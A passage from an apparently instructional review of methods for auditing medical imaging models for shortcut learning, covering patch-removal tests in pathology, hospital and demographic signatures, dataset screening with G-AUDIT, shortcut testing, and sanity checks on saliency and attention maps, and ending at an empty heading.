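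A property that never appears in the pairs may still matter to the classifier. For example, DeGrave notes that generators of this type probably seldom change the size of a lesion. How often dermatologists notice a difference is also only a rough guide to how much it affects the score, because a change that is hard to see can have a considerable effect.

Newer methods give the auditor more control over the edit. Sourget and colleagues describe two that use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Weng and colleagues' method uses an automatically generated mask to limit the edit to one area. Pérez-García and colleagues' method has the user mark one area to change and another to preserve, and describe the change in words.

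### Removing and adding patches on a slide

An attention-based MIL model takes a slide as a list of patches, so patches can be removed without filling the gap. HIPPO (Histopathology Interventions of Patches for Predictive Outcomes), a method from Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, deletes patches from a slide's list or adds patches from another slide. The model's response to such an edited slide may not be a fair guide to its response to real tissue.

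Deleting some patches doesn't alter the raw attention scores of the others, whose weights simply grow until they sum to 1 again. If the removed patches S had a total weight of A, the new slide feature is

z′ = (z − Σ aᵢ hᵢ) / (1 − A)

where the sum runs over the patches in S. In the earlier three-patch example, removing the first patch raises the weights of the other two from 0.11 to 0.5 each. Removing a region therefore also amplifies everything that remains.

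Because of the formula, these tests also require little computation. The encoder, which does most of the computing, processes each patch once, and Kaczmarzyk and colleagues saved its output for reuse. Each altered slide then requires only a new average and a pass through the small final classifier. The researchers also applied the method to a transformer, in which patches influence one another's features. The formula does not hold for that model, so every altered slide needs a full run of the slide-level network.

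### From single effects to specificity and sensitivity

For n positive slides and a threshold of 0.5, the necessity test gives a specificity and the sufficiency test gives a sensitivity:

specificity = (tumour-removed slides with a score of 0.5 or less) / n

sensitivity = (tumour-only or tumour-in-normal slides with a score above 0.5) / (number of such slides)

These figures count how many slides cross the threshold, not how much their scores change. A slide whose score falls from 0.99 to 0.55 fails the necessity test despite an effect of 0.44, while one that falls from 0.52 to 0.48 passes with an effect of 0.04. Reporting the average effect too is therefore useful.

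A program that calls every slide negative would have perfect specificity on the tumour-removed slides. This matters in practice because one of the six models that Kaczmarzyk and colleagues audited had missed 19 of the 49 positive slides before they removed any tumour. An auditor can avoid this problem by counting only the slides in which the model originally detected tumour.

The sufficiency test is harder when the tumour patches are placed in a normal slide than when they are the only patches on the slide. On a tumour-only slide, all the attention is divided among the tumour patches, but in a normal slide it is also spread over thousands of other patches. A model might therefore pass the tumour-only version and fail the other when the tumour is small.

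Adding a tumour to a single normal slide, the host, could give an unusual result, so the auditor averages over n hosts:

average effect of S = (1/n) Σ [f(Xᵢ with S) − f(Xᵢ)]

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues averaged only the first term, the score after the addition, and called the result an average treatment effect. This is close to the average change in score if the model gives every normal host slide a score near 0. But a host slide that already scores 0.6 would count as a detection even if adding the tumour didn't change its score. The 3,920 artificial slides in their lymph-node test also provide less evidence than that number suggests, because they combine 49 tumours with 80 hosts. A confidence interval should reflect those smaller numbers.

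The same calculations work without an outline of the disease. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained models to predict the risk of death from breast cancer and melanoma. They used a cell-classification program to find patches with tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes, immune cells that generally indicate a better prognosis. For each high-risk slide, they added these patches from low-risk slides and averaged the resulting risks. They also removed the lymphocyte patches from low-risk slides.

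| Test | Breast cancer, mean risk score | Melanoma, mean risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Lymphocytes added to high-risk slides | 0.37 to 0.20 | 0.60 to 0.25 |
| Lymphocytes removed from low-risk slides | 0.002 to 0.005 | 0.064 to 0.126 |

The additions had a large effect, but to attribute it to the lymphocytes, an auditor would also have to add lymphocyte-free patches from the same low-risk slides. Removing the lymphocytes in breast cancer raised the predicted risk by 179 per cent in relative terms, but only by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they were far from necessary for a low-risk prediction. The results are also better evidence about the models than about the diseases. The melanoma model ranked pairs of patients correctly only 55.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

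### Choosing the patches, and the number of runs

HIPPO has three ways to choose patches. In the first, HIPPO-knowledge, an expert's outline or another program defines the region. In the second, HIPPO-attention, the auditor removes the patches with the highest attention weights, such as the top 1 per cent, to see whether they matter. Both methods need two runs per slide, one before the change and one after. The first run also produces the attention weights.

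The third is a greedy search, for cases where nobody knows which tissue matters:

1. Run the model on the whole slide.
2. Remove one patch, record the effect and put the patch back. Do this for every remaining patch.
3. On a slide that the model calls positive, permanently remove the patch with the largest effect. On a slide that it calls negative, remove the patch with the most negative effect, which was holding the score down most.
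4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the planned number of patches is gone.

For a slide with N patches, the first round takes N runs, the second N − 1, and so on. Removing R patches therefore takes

1 + RN − R(R − 1)/2

runs, if the program reuses the score from the end of each round. To save time, it can remove several patches per round, as Kaczmarzyk and colleagues did in one experiment with batches of ten.

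| Choice of patches | Runs for an average CAMELYON16 slide (10,250 patches) |
|---|---|
| Expert outline | 2 |
| Highest attention weights | 2 |
| Greedy search, 100 patches, one per round | about 1,020,000 |
| Greedy search, 100 patches, ten per round | about 102,000 |

To find the largest tumour that a model would miss, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues removed all tumour from a slide and then put patches back one at a time. They always chose the patch that left the score lowest, and stopped when the prediction turned positive.

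Redundant cues are a problem for greedy search, as they are for occlusion. On a slide with two metastases, removing any single patch may hardly change the score, so the first choices may be close to arbitrary. The search also selects patches because they change the score on that slide, so a large effect there is expected. Adding them to other slides is a better test of whether the tissue affects the score in general.

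### A small audit from hypothesis to reported number

In a hypothetical example, a hospital wants to know whether a model calls lymph nodes positive because of the tumour in them. It has 50 positive and 20 normal slides that were not used in training. Before running the test, the auditor decides that removing the tumour should reverse at least 95 per cent of the positive predictions.

The test needs an outline of every metastasis, since any left in the image could keep the prediction positive. One pathologist draws the outlines and a second checks the remaining tissue. The auditor then runs the model on the unaltered slides. The model detects 45 of the 50, and the auditor reports the five misses separately.

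Next the auditor deletes every patch that touches an outline. This turns 36 of the 45 predictions negative (80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 66 to 89). The mean score falls from 0.93 to 0.24, an average effect of 0.69.

As a control, the auditor deletes an equal number of tumour-free patches from each of the 45 slides, in connected blocks, and repeats this at 100 different places per slide. Deleting scattered patches would be a weaker control because it would remove a little of every kind of tissue, whereas the real deletion removes all of one kind. Of the 4,500 control runs, 45 (1 per cent) turn negative, and the average effect is 0.02. Loss of tissue therefore explains very little of the 0.69 effect.

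Most slides have plenty of tissue for this control. The median positive slide in the CAMELYON16 test set has 102 tumour patches, about 1 per cent of an average slide. But the mean is 1,320, because a few slides contain very large tumours. Where tumour fills more than half of the tissue, no equal area of tumour-free tissue is left, and the auditor has to exclude the slide from the comparison and report the exclusion.

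To test sufficiency, the auditor adds the tumour from each of the 50 positive slides to each of the 20 normal ones. The model classifies 880 of the 1,000 artificial slides as positive, a sensitivity of 0.88. When the auditor instead adds the same number of patches from other normal slides, the model classifies 10 of 1,000 as positive. The whole audit takes about 6,600 model runs, far fewer than a greedy search of one slide, so most of the effort is the pathologists' work.

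Nine slides stay positive after the auditor deletes the outlined tumour. When the auditor also deletes a rim 256 micrometres wide around each outline, six turn negative, which suggests that the model responds to tissue next to the tumour. A greedy search of the other three leads the second pathologist to an overlooked metastasis in one. Correcting only that slide would bias the result in the model's favour, because the 36 slides that passed were not searched again. The auditor has to recheck all 45 in the same way before changing the 80 per cent pass rate.

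## The case for looking for cues that have no location

Deleting the tumour from a slide leaves the stain, the scanner's colour balance and the file compression unchanged in every other patch. These cues have no outline, so an auditor cannot remove them by removing a region. The formula for attention-based MIL shows why. Suppose a hospital's stain shifts the features of every patch by the same amount c, so that hᵢ = tᵢ + c, where tᵢ describes the tissue. Because the attention weights sum to 1,

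z = Σ aᵢ (tᵢ + c) = Σ aᵢ tᵢ + c

The slide feature therefore contains the full shift c, however many patches the auditor deletes.

A model can even pass a necessity test while using such a cue. Suppose it classifies a slide as positive when the evidence totals more than 2.5 points, with tumour contributing 2 and one hospital's stain contributing 1. A slide with both scores 3. Removing the tumour lowers the score to 1 and makes the result negative, so the model seems to depend on the tumour alone. At a hospital with a different stain, the same tumour scores only 2, and the model misses it.

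Researchers who worry about these cues therefore audit the dataset and the model's features. They measure how well a cue predicts the label and how easily a network can detect it in the image. Proving that a particular model uses the cue takes a further experiment.

### Hospital signatures in The Cancer Genome Atlas

In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise which hospital had submitted a slide to TCGA. Across six cancer types, the average AUC for telling one hospital from the rest ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. Hospitals differ in how they fix and stain tissue, and in their scanners and file compression. Their patients differ too, but a network that received only clinical characteristics, such as age and tumour stage, had an average AUC of 0.623.

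The usual remedy is stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of all slides towards a common standard. It only modestly lowered the AUC for recognising the hospital, and the average AUC stayed above 0.85 with every method the researchers tried. Normalisation changes overall colour but has little effect on texture, which also differed between hospitals. Howard and colleagues also added an artificial staining fault to 23 of 69 breast cancer slides from a single hospital. A network identified the altered slides with an AUC of 1.00, and converting the slides to greyscale reduced this only to 0.934.

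To test whether these signatures inflate results, the researchers trained models to predict 58 clinical, genetic and demographic properties under two kinds of cross-validation. In cross-validation, developers divide the data into parts and test on each part in turn after training on the others. The standard version mixed slides from each hospital across the parts, while the other kept all of a hospital's slides together. When each hospital's slides stayed together, the AUC was 0.069 lower on average, and the models could no longer predict 20 of the 56 properties they could predict under the standard version.

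| Property predicted | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Mucinous type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Detection changed little for properties that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade, and for some mutations, including TP53 in breast cancer and BRAF in colorectal cancer. Several of the mutations that became undetectable are rare, so chance may explain part of those drops.

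An obvious explanation for the ancestry result is that hospitals serve different populations. The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast cancer collection where most patients had African ancestry. Models trained on slides from all the hospitals wrongly predicted African ancestry there more often than models trained without that hospital's slides. This is consistent with the first group having learned to associate the hospital's staining with African ancestry, although the test included only three patients of European ancestry.

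### Medical centres in pathology foundation models

Foundation models see far more slides than these earlier networks, so one might hope that they learn to ignore the hospital. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tests this with a robustness index. For each image, the index compares the images with the most similar features, its nearest neighbours. As *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) explains it, the index is

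robustness index = neighbours of the same biological class / neighbours from the same medical centre

If 30 of an image's 50 nearest neighbours show the same cancer type and 40 come from the same hospital, the index is 0.75. A neighbour can count in both groups. A value below 1 means the hospital shapes the features more than the cancer type does.

Only one of the ten foundation models in the comparison, Virchow2, had an index above 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises this result, adds that for all but one of the models, a classifier could identify the medical centre from the features with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy. Errors in predicting cancer type came from similar-looking images of other cancer types from the same hospital. These errors are better evidence that information about the centre affects predictions than the classifier's accuracy, which only shows that the features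 contain that information.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a later comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, with robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877. These scores do not seem comparable with the first index, which has no upper limit, because the later work defines a point of full robustness, which no model reached. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692). Normalising the stain and correcting the features for differences between centres did not remove the drop in performance from one centre to another.

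Developers now try to train the signature out of existing models. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applies this approach to ten models and tests them on PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres.

### Patient traits in pathology slides

A pathologist cannot normally tell a patient's race from a slide. In December 2025, a team led by Harvard Medical School reported that pathology models can extract such information. The team tested four models on slides of 20 cancer types. *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, Caruso's account of the study for the school, reports that accuracy differed by self-reported race, gender or age in about 29 per cent of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had more trouble telling lung cancer subtypes apart in African American patients and in men.

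The researchers offer three explanations for the performance gaps between groups. Some groups supply fewer training slides, though gaps also appeared where the numbers were similar. Some cancers are more common in certain groups, so models train on more examples of them from those groups. Models may also detect mutations that are more common in one group and use them as a sign of the cancer type, which works less well for patients from groups where the mutation is rare. Only the last explanation involves a shortcut, because the first two can produce gaps even in a model that uses only the tumour's appearance.

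Their remedy, FAIR-Path, uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give some images similar features and others different ones. It emphasises differences between cancer types and plays down differences between demographic groups. It reduced the gaps by about 88 per cent. This fits the idea that demographic information contributed to the errors, but separating cancer types more sharply could narrow the gaps by itself.

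An earlier release, Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*, reported gaps by race, age and type of health insurance, and suggested that large foundation models may narrow them. Insurance has no direct effect on tissue, so the insurance gap probably reflects something correlated with it, such as the hospital or how early doctors found the cancer.

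### Race, sex and individual devices in radiology

Radiological images carry similar information. Networks can recognise where a radiograph was taken, as in the pneumonia and knee studies. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) showed that networks can also recognise a patient's race. This raised the concern that a disease model could use race even if no one supplied it.

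*ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for auditing image features, found that the features of RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest radiographs, separated men and women almost completely in a sample of 1,491 images. The toolkit combines several detectors because a single detector can raise false alarms. On artificial data with no planted cue, three of the 12 detectors reported a cue. Requiring at least seven to agree eliminated these false alarms, but only five of the 12 found a weak planted cue, so the seven-detector rule would have missed it.

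Even two devices of the same model can leave different traces. Bender, Knopp and colleagues, in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, in which pulses of light make tissue emit ultrasound. Networks identified the individual device with 100 per cent accuracy. When the device was correlated with illness, models trained to detect the disease used the device's signature. A hospital that scans patients on one machine and healthy volunteers on another could therefore create a shortcut, even if both machines came from the same manufacturer.

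### G-AUDIT, step by step

An auditor can look for this kind of problem before anyone trains a disease model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026) proposes a method for this, G-AUDIT. It extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), a screening method for medical image datasets, to text and tables. G-AUDIT scores each recorded attribute, such as age, hospital or scanner, on its utility for predicting the label and its detectability in the image.

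1. The auditor lists the attributes recorded for each image. These can describe the patient, the hospital, the device or the image file.
2. A program computes the utility of each attribute A for the label Y as the mutual information H(Y) − H(Y|A). H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. The program also corrects for chance and for the number of categories.
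3. A network learns to predict the attribute from the image. Cross-validation gives every image a prediction Â from a network that did not train on it. The detectability is the mutual information between A and Â.
4. The auditor plots the two scores against each other and ranks the attributes. Those with high values on both are the likeliest shortcuts.

Step 3 needs care when the disease changes the image. If most cancers came from scanner A, a network could guess the scanner by recognising cancer. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train a separate network on the images with each label, so that recognising the disease no longer helps to identify the scanner. They do not separate the labels when the data influence the outcome, as when intensive-care measurements predict death, because the separation can then create a false association.

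Suppose a collection has 100 slides with cancer and 100 without. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the correction for chance. For a balanced yes-or-no attribute that matches the label, or that the network predicts correctly, in a share q of cases, with errors equally common in both directions, the mutual information is

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

| Attribute | Cancer slides with it | Healthy slides with it | Utility | Network correct | Detectability |
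|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 80 | 20 | 0.28 | 95% | 0.71 |
| Patient over 60 | 65 | 35 | 0.07 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Male patient | 50 | 50 | 0 | 90% | 0.53 |

The scanner ranks first. A model that recognised only the scanner would have an AUC of 0.80, by the formula for a cue that is either present or absent. A network can easily detect a patient's sex, but sex doesn't help predict the label in this collection, so using it doesn't lower the training loss.

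The example also shows a weakness in the detectability score. A network trained only on the cancer slides could be right 80 per cent of the time by always predicting "scanner A", and one trained only on the healthy slides could do the same with "scanner B". If the auditor pools their predictions, the detectability is 0.28, although neither network learned anything from the images. The auditor should therefore compare the result with the score obtained by always predicting the more common scanner in each group.

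Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An audit limited to patient traits would have missed the top two cues. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the network must have inferred the original height from other traces, perhaps of the camera or clinic. Skin colour had no utility in this collection and so was an unlikely shortcut, but a model could still perform poorly on darker skin if it had seen few examples.

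Because a utility of 0.05 sounds negligible, the researchers translated it into a loss of AUC. They stamped an artificial mark on the images and varied how often it matched the label. At each level of agreement, they trained a model and tested it on images where the mark always contradicted the label. At the utilities measured for year and image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. If the label and the mark were both balanced, a utility of 0.05 would mean they agree in only about 63 per cent of images. The fall of 0.2 is an approximate upper bound, since the mark is perfectly detectable and a new hospital will rarely reverse a link completely.

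G-AUDIT can only assess recorded attributes, and its ranking does not distinguish a shortcut from valid evidence. A symptom that follows from the disease can score high on both measures, so Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to people who know the medicine. Since the method examines a dataset before training, it cannot show what a trained model does.

### Shortcut testing

Auditors often examine a finished model by freezing it and training a small classifier to predict a trait from its features. If the classifier succeeds, the model encodes the trait, but, as the OSCAR experiments suggested, this does not prove that the model uses it. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) instead vary how strongly a model encodes a trait and observe whether its errors change.

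The researchers began with a network that detected pleural effusion on chest radiographs and gave it a second output that predicted the patient's age from the same features. During training, each output sends corrections back to the layers that produce those features, and the researchers multiplied the age corrections by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features carry more information about age, and a negative one removes some of it. They trained five networks with each of 25 factors, 125 networks in all.

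For each of the 125 networks, Brown and colleagues trained a simple age predictor on the frozen features and measured its average error in years. Useful values lie between 6.4 years, the error of a network trained only to predict age, and 13.6 years, the error from always guessing the average age. They also measured separation, which is how steeply the sensitivity and the false positive rate changed with age, with 0 meaning no steady change. They take it as the sign of a shortcut if separation falls across the networks as the age error rises, meaning that networks that encode less information about age treat patients of different ages more equally.

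They repeated the test after choosing training images that widened or removed the age difference between patients with and without an effusion. They also repeated it with a dermatology model that recognised acne.

| Finding and training data | Difference in mean age | Correlation of age error with separation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
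| Effusion, balanced | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The test responded to the planted bias as it should. The biased effusion data gave a slightly higher average AUC than the original data (0.901 versus 0.882) but made the networks much less fair.

Some networks trained on the balanced effusion data encoded age about as well as some trained on the biased data, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Their performance changed by an average of 1.6 per cent per decade of life in the balanced group and 47 per cent in the biased group. An auditor who measured only how well the features predict age would have judged these networks alike. This is the clearest evidence here that encoding a trait is different from depending on it.

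Brown and colleagues present acne as the opposite case. The model encoded age strongly and was less sensitive in older patients, but they found no significant link between the age encoding and the gap in sensitivity. They suggest the gap has other causes, such as differences in how the disease looks or poorer labels. However, the correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, and the p-value is only just above 0.05. Each data point is a trained network rather than a patient, so training more networks might have changed the conclusion.

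The researchers also tested race as a cue for an enlarged heart on CheXpert radiographs. How equal the error rates were for Black and White patients depended on how strongly the network encoded race (a correlation of 0.469, p below 0.001). Some of the altered networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so using race had not made the original more accurate. The test detects such a dependence but does not measure how much harm it does, and an auditor must be able to retrain the model many times.

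### Keeping hospitals apart and separating features

Once an auditor has found such a cue, a simple first step is to keep all of each hospital's images in either the training data or the test data. Whole hospitals rarely divide into equal groups, so Howard and colleagues use an optimisation program to assign them to three parts, making the share of patients with the property as similar as possible in each. The program matched the balance of an ordinary split exactly for 32 of the 58 properties. It did badly on some colorectal data, which came from fewer hospitals. For microsatellite instability, one part contained more than three-quarters of the patients.

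Splitting the data by hospital gives a more realistic score, but the model may still learn hospital signatures from its training data. The split also does not separate biological properties that occur together everywhere. Models could still predict BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability when Howard and colleagues kept hospitals apart, but models for either one did much worse in Dawood and colleagues' stratified tests.

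Other remedies change how the model is trained. Müller and Berens compared several of these on data in which a confounder matched the label in 95 per cent of training images. For pleural effusion, the confounder was the patient's sex. For drusen, which are small deposits under the retina, it was an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail from the whole image.

The simplest remedy, rebalancing, repeats images with rare combinations of label and confounder until all combinations are equally common. With a 95 to 5 split, each rare image appears about 19 times as often as a common one. Feature disentanglement instead divides the features into a part z₁ for the disease and a part z₂ for the confounder, and penalises any statistical dependence D between them:

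loss = classification loss + λ D(z₁, z₂)

The factor λ sets the penalty's strength. One version measures D by distance correlation, which is zero only when the two parts are independent. Another, MINE, trains an extra network to estimate the mutual information between the two parts. Adversarial training alters a single set of features until a second classifier can no longer predict the confounder from them.

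Müller and Berens tested each model on images in which the link between label and confounder was reversed. They also measured how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier could predict the confounder from the disease features. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Method | Effusion, AUC | Sex predicted from disease features | Drusen, AUC | Filter predicted from disease features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
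| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| MINE | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |

Distance correlation with rebalancing was the most consistent method across the datasets, though on radiographs it barely improved on rebalancing alone. Rebalancing alone left much more information about sex in the disease features but reached almost the same AUC, which is another case of a model encoding a trait without depending on it heavily. MINE did nearly as well without rebalancing, but it needs extra training steps for its second network.

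All these methods require a confounder label for every training image, so they cannot correct for a cue that nobody has recorded. The link in the main experiment was also unusually strong. When Müller and Berens varied its strength on images of handwritten digits, with stroke thickness as the confounder, the methods brought no substantial gain until the match exceeded about 85 per cent.

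## Do heatmaps and attention maps show what drives a prediction?

Suppose that an attention-based MIL model classifies a slide with only three patches, and that its last classifier is linear. Each patch then has a score of its own, and the slide's score is the average of the patch scores, weighted by attention. If the attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the patch scores are 0, 4 and −2, the slide's score is

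0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.0

If these scores are log-odds, anything above 0 is a positive prediction. The table shows the result after an auditor removes one patch and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1.

| Patch removed | Remaining weights | Slide score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| First | 0.75, 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Second | 0.86, 0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
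| Third | 0.67, 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.79 |

An attention map of this slide would be brightest on the first patch, but removing that patch makes the model more confident. The second patch has half as much attention and is the only one whose removal turns the prediction negative. For any patch with weight aᵢ and score sᵢ on a slide with score f, the effect of the patch is

E = f − (f − aᵢsᵢ) / (1 − aᵢ) = aᵢ(sᵢ − f) / (1 − aᵢ)

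A larger attention weight increases a patch's effect on the slide's score, but an attention map does not show whether that effect raises or lowers the score. The direction depends on whether the patch scores higher or lower than the slide as a whole. For example, a patch that scores zero adds nothing to the weighted sum, but it can still lower the slide's score by taking weight away from a patch with a positive score.

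Gradient-based heatmaps do not use attention weights, so researchers have tested them differently, beginning with whether a map changes when the model does.

### Randomised weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. Another shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses,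 the maps would not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. The same was true of guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. The maps from both guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

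After the researchers randomised the model's top layers, the signed values in the integrated gradients map had almost no rank correlation with the original ones. But the bird in the photograph was still recognisable in the map after they had randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. A viewer could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation of the prediction.

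Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, repeated the randomised-weight test on chest radiographs with eight saliency methods. A method passed if randomising the whole network changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's image. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed on both, as it had in the earlier study. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM also passed on both, although they had failed in the earlier study.

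The outcome of these tests therefore depends partly on the images and on the threshold for passing. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) demonstrated the dependence on images directly by putting two objects, such as a digit and a shape, into each image and training one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from the maps of a random network. The paper found no reason in these results to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation.

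If a map stays the same whatever the network has learned, it fails such a test and cannot reveal a shortcut in that network. A map that passes may still highlight the wrong region.

### Agreement with a doctor

Many studies evaluate heatmaps by comparing them with a radiologist's outline of the disease. This tests whether the heatmap agrees with the radiologist, not whether it shows what the model used. Innani and colleagues distinguish causability (whether an explanation fits what a pathologist knows) from causal validity (whether changing the highlighted feature changes the prediction). An explanation can have one without the other. If a model relies on a pen mark, a faithful map will highlight it, and any pathologist will disagree with the map.

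Arun and colleagues treated each pixel's value in a map as a prediction of whether that pixel lay inside the outlined disease. They scored these predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a perfect map gets 1. For comparison, they also scored a network trained specifically to locate the disease (a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia) and a single average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, which is the same for every patient.

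| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the eight methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best of the eight methods (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to find the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For pneumonia, the average outline scored higher than seven of the eight methods, even though it uses neither the classifier nor the patient's image. A good localisation score may therefore reflect little more than where the disease usually appears. For two of the methods, maps from a network with random weights located pneumonia better than maps from the trained network.

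XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over segments of the image, agreed best with the radiologists and gave the most similar maps for separately trained networks, but it failed the randomised-weight test on both diseases. This may be because the segments come from the image itself, so they follow anatomical borders whatever the network has learned. A developer who selected a method by its agreement with the radiologists would therefore have ended up with one that depends rather weakly on the model.

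Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, added a comparison with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on CheXpert images as the reference, and three others outlined the same findings to show how closely doctors agree. The researchers tested seven saliency methods on averaged predictions from 30 networks. They measured overlap by dividing the area two outlines share by the total area they cover together. They also measured the hit rate, which is how often a heatmap's brightest point lies inside the reference outline. They counted only images in which the model had detected the finding, so missed diagnoses do not explain the results.

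Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap was 26.6 per cent lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4 per cent lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2 per cent for overlap. Findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places were the hardest. Grad-CAM had a better overlap than the radiologists on atelectasis and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

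The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is the most relevant to shortcut learning. The model detected them with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay on the device in only 35.7 per cent of cases. Thin tubes are hard to locate on a coarse map. An auditor using Grad-CAM maps to check whether a pneumothorax model relies on chest drains could therefore miss that reliance.

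Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether poor localisation comes from the map or the model. If a model relies on the wrong region, a faithful map would also score badly.

More recent studies report better agreement. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM maps of 912 CT images had an overlap of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines and a hit rate of 0.91. Three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent when they reread the scans with the maps, though some of that gain may come from seeing each scan a second time. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave 100 heatmaps of chest radiographs an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correct predictions, but the clinicians saw attention to artefacts in 9 of them. These results suggest that the maps can help a reader find a lesion,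 but the overlap and the ratings still don't measure whether the prediction would change without the highlighted region.

### Blue squares on the healthy slides

To test faithfulness directly, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added an artificial shortcut to CAMELYON16, so they knew which cue the model was likely to use. They added a blue square 768 micrometres wide to every negative slide, to imitate a pathologist's pen mark, and left the slides with metastases unchanged. They did this by running one blue patch through the UNI encoder and adding 36 copies of its features to each negative slide's list of patch features.

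A model trained on these slides had a balanced accuracy of 1.0 on the test set. On positive slides, its attention map gave high importance to the metastases, as a pathologist would hope. But the predictions did not change when the researchers deleted all the tumour patches.

They then ran HIPPO's greedy search on a positive slide. No patch had an effect larger than 0.02, and the effects were spread over the whole slide. For a model trained on the original slides, the largest effect was 0.09, and the patches with large effects lay inside the pathologists' outlines. Even 0.09 is small, probably because removing a single patch leaves the rest of the tumour in place. The pattern was the same on five more slides.

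The experiment shows that an attention map can highlight the tumour even when the model does not need the tumour for its prediction. A map that highlights the tumour is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of shortcuts.

However, this test was hard for any map because the model had apparently learned to classify slides without a blue square as positive, and a map cannot highlight a missing square. Attention weights must sum to 1, so on a positive slide they have to fall on some tissue. An auditor who also inspected negative slides, where the square was present, might have seen it highlighted. HIPPO did not locate the square on the positive slides either, but it ruled out the tumour as the reason for the prediction. Adding the blue patches to a positive slide would have tested the effect of the square itself.

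### High-attention tissue in prognosis models

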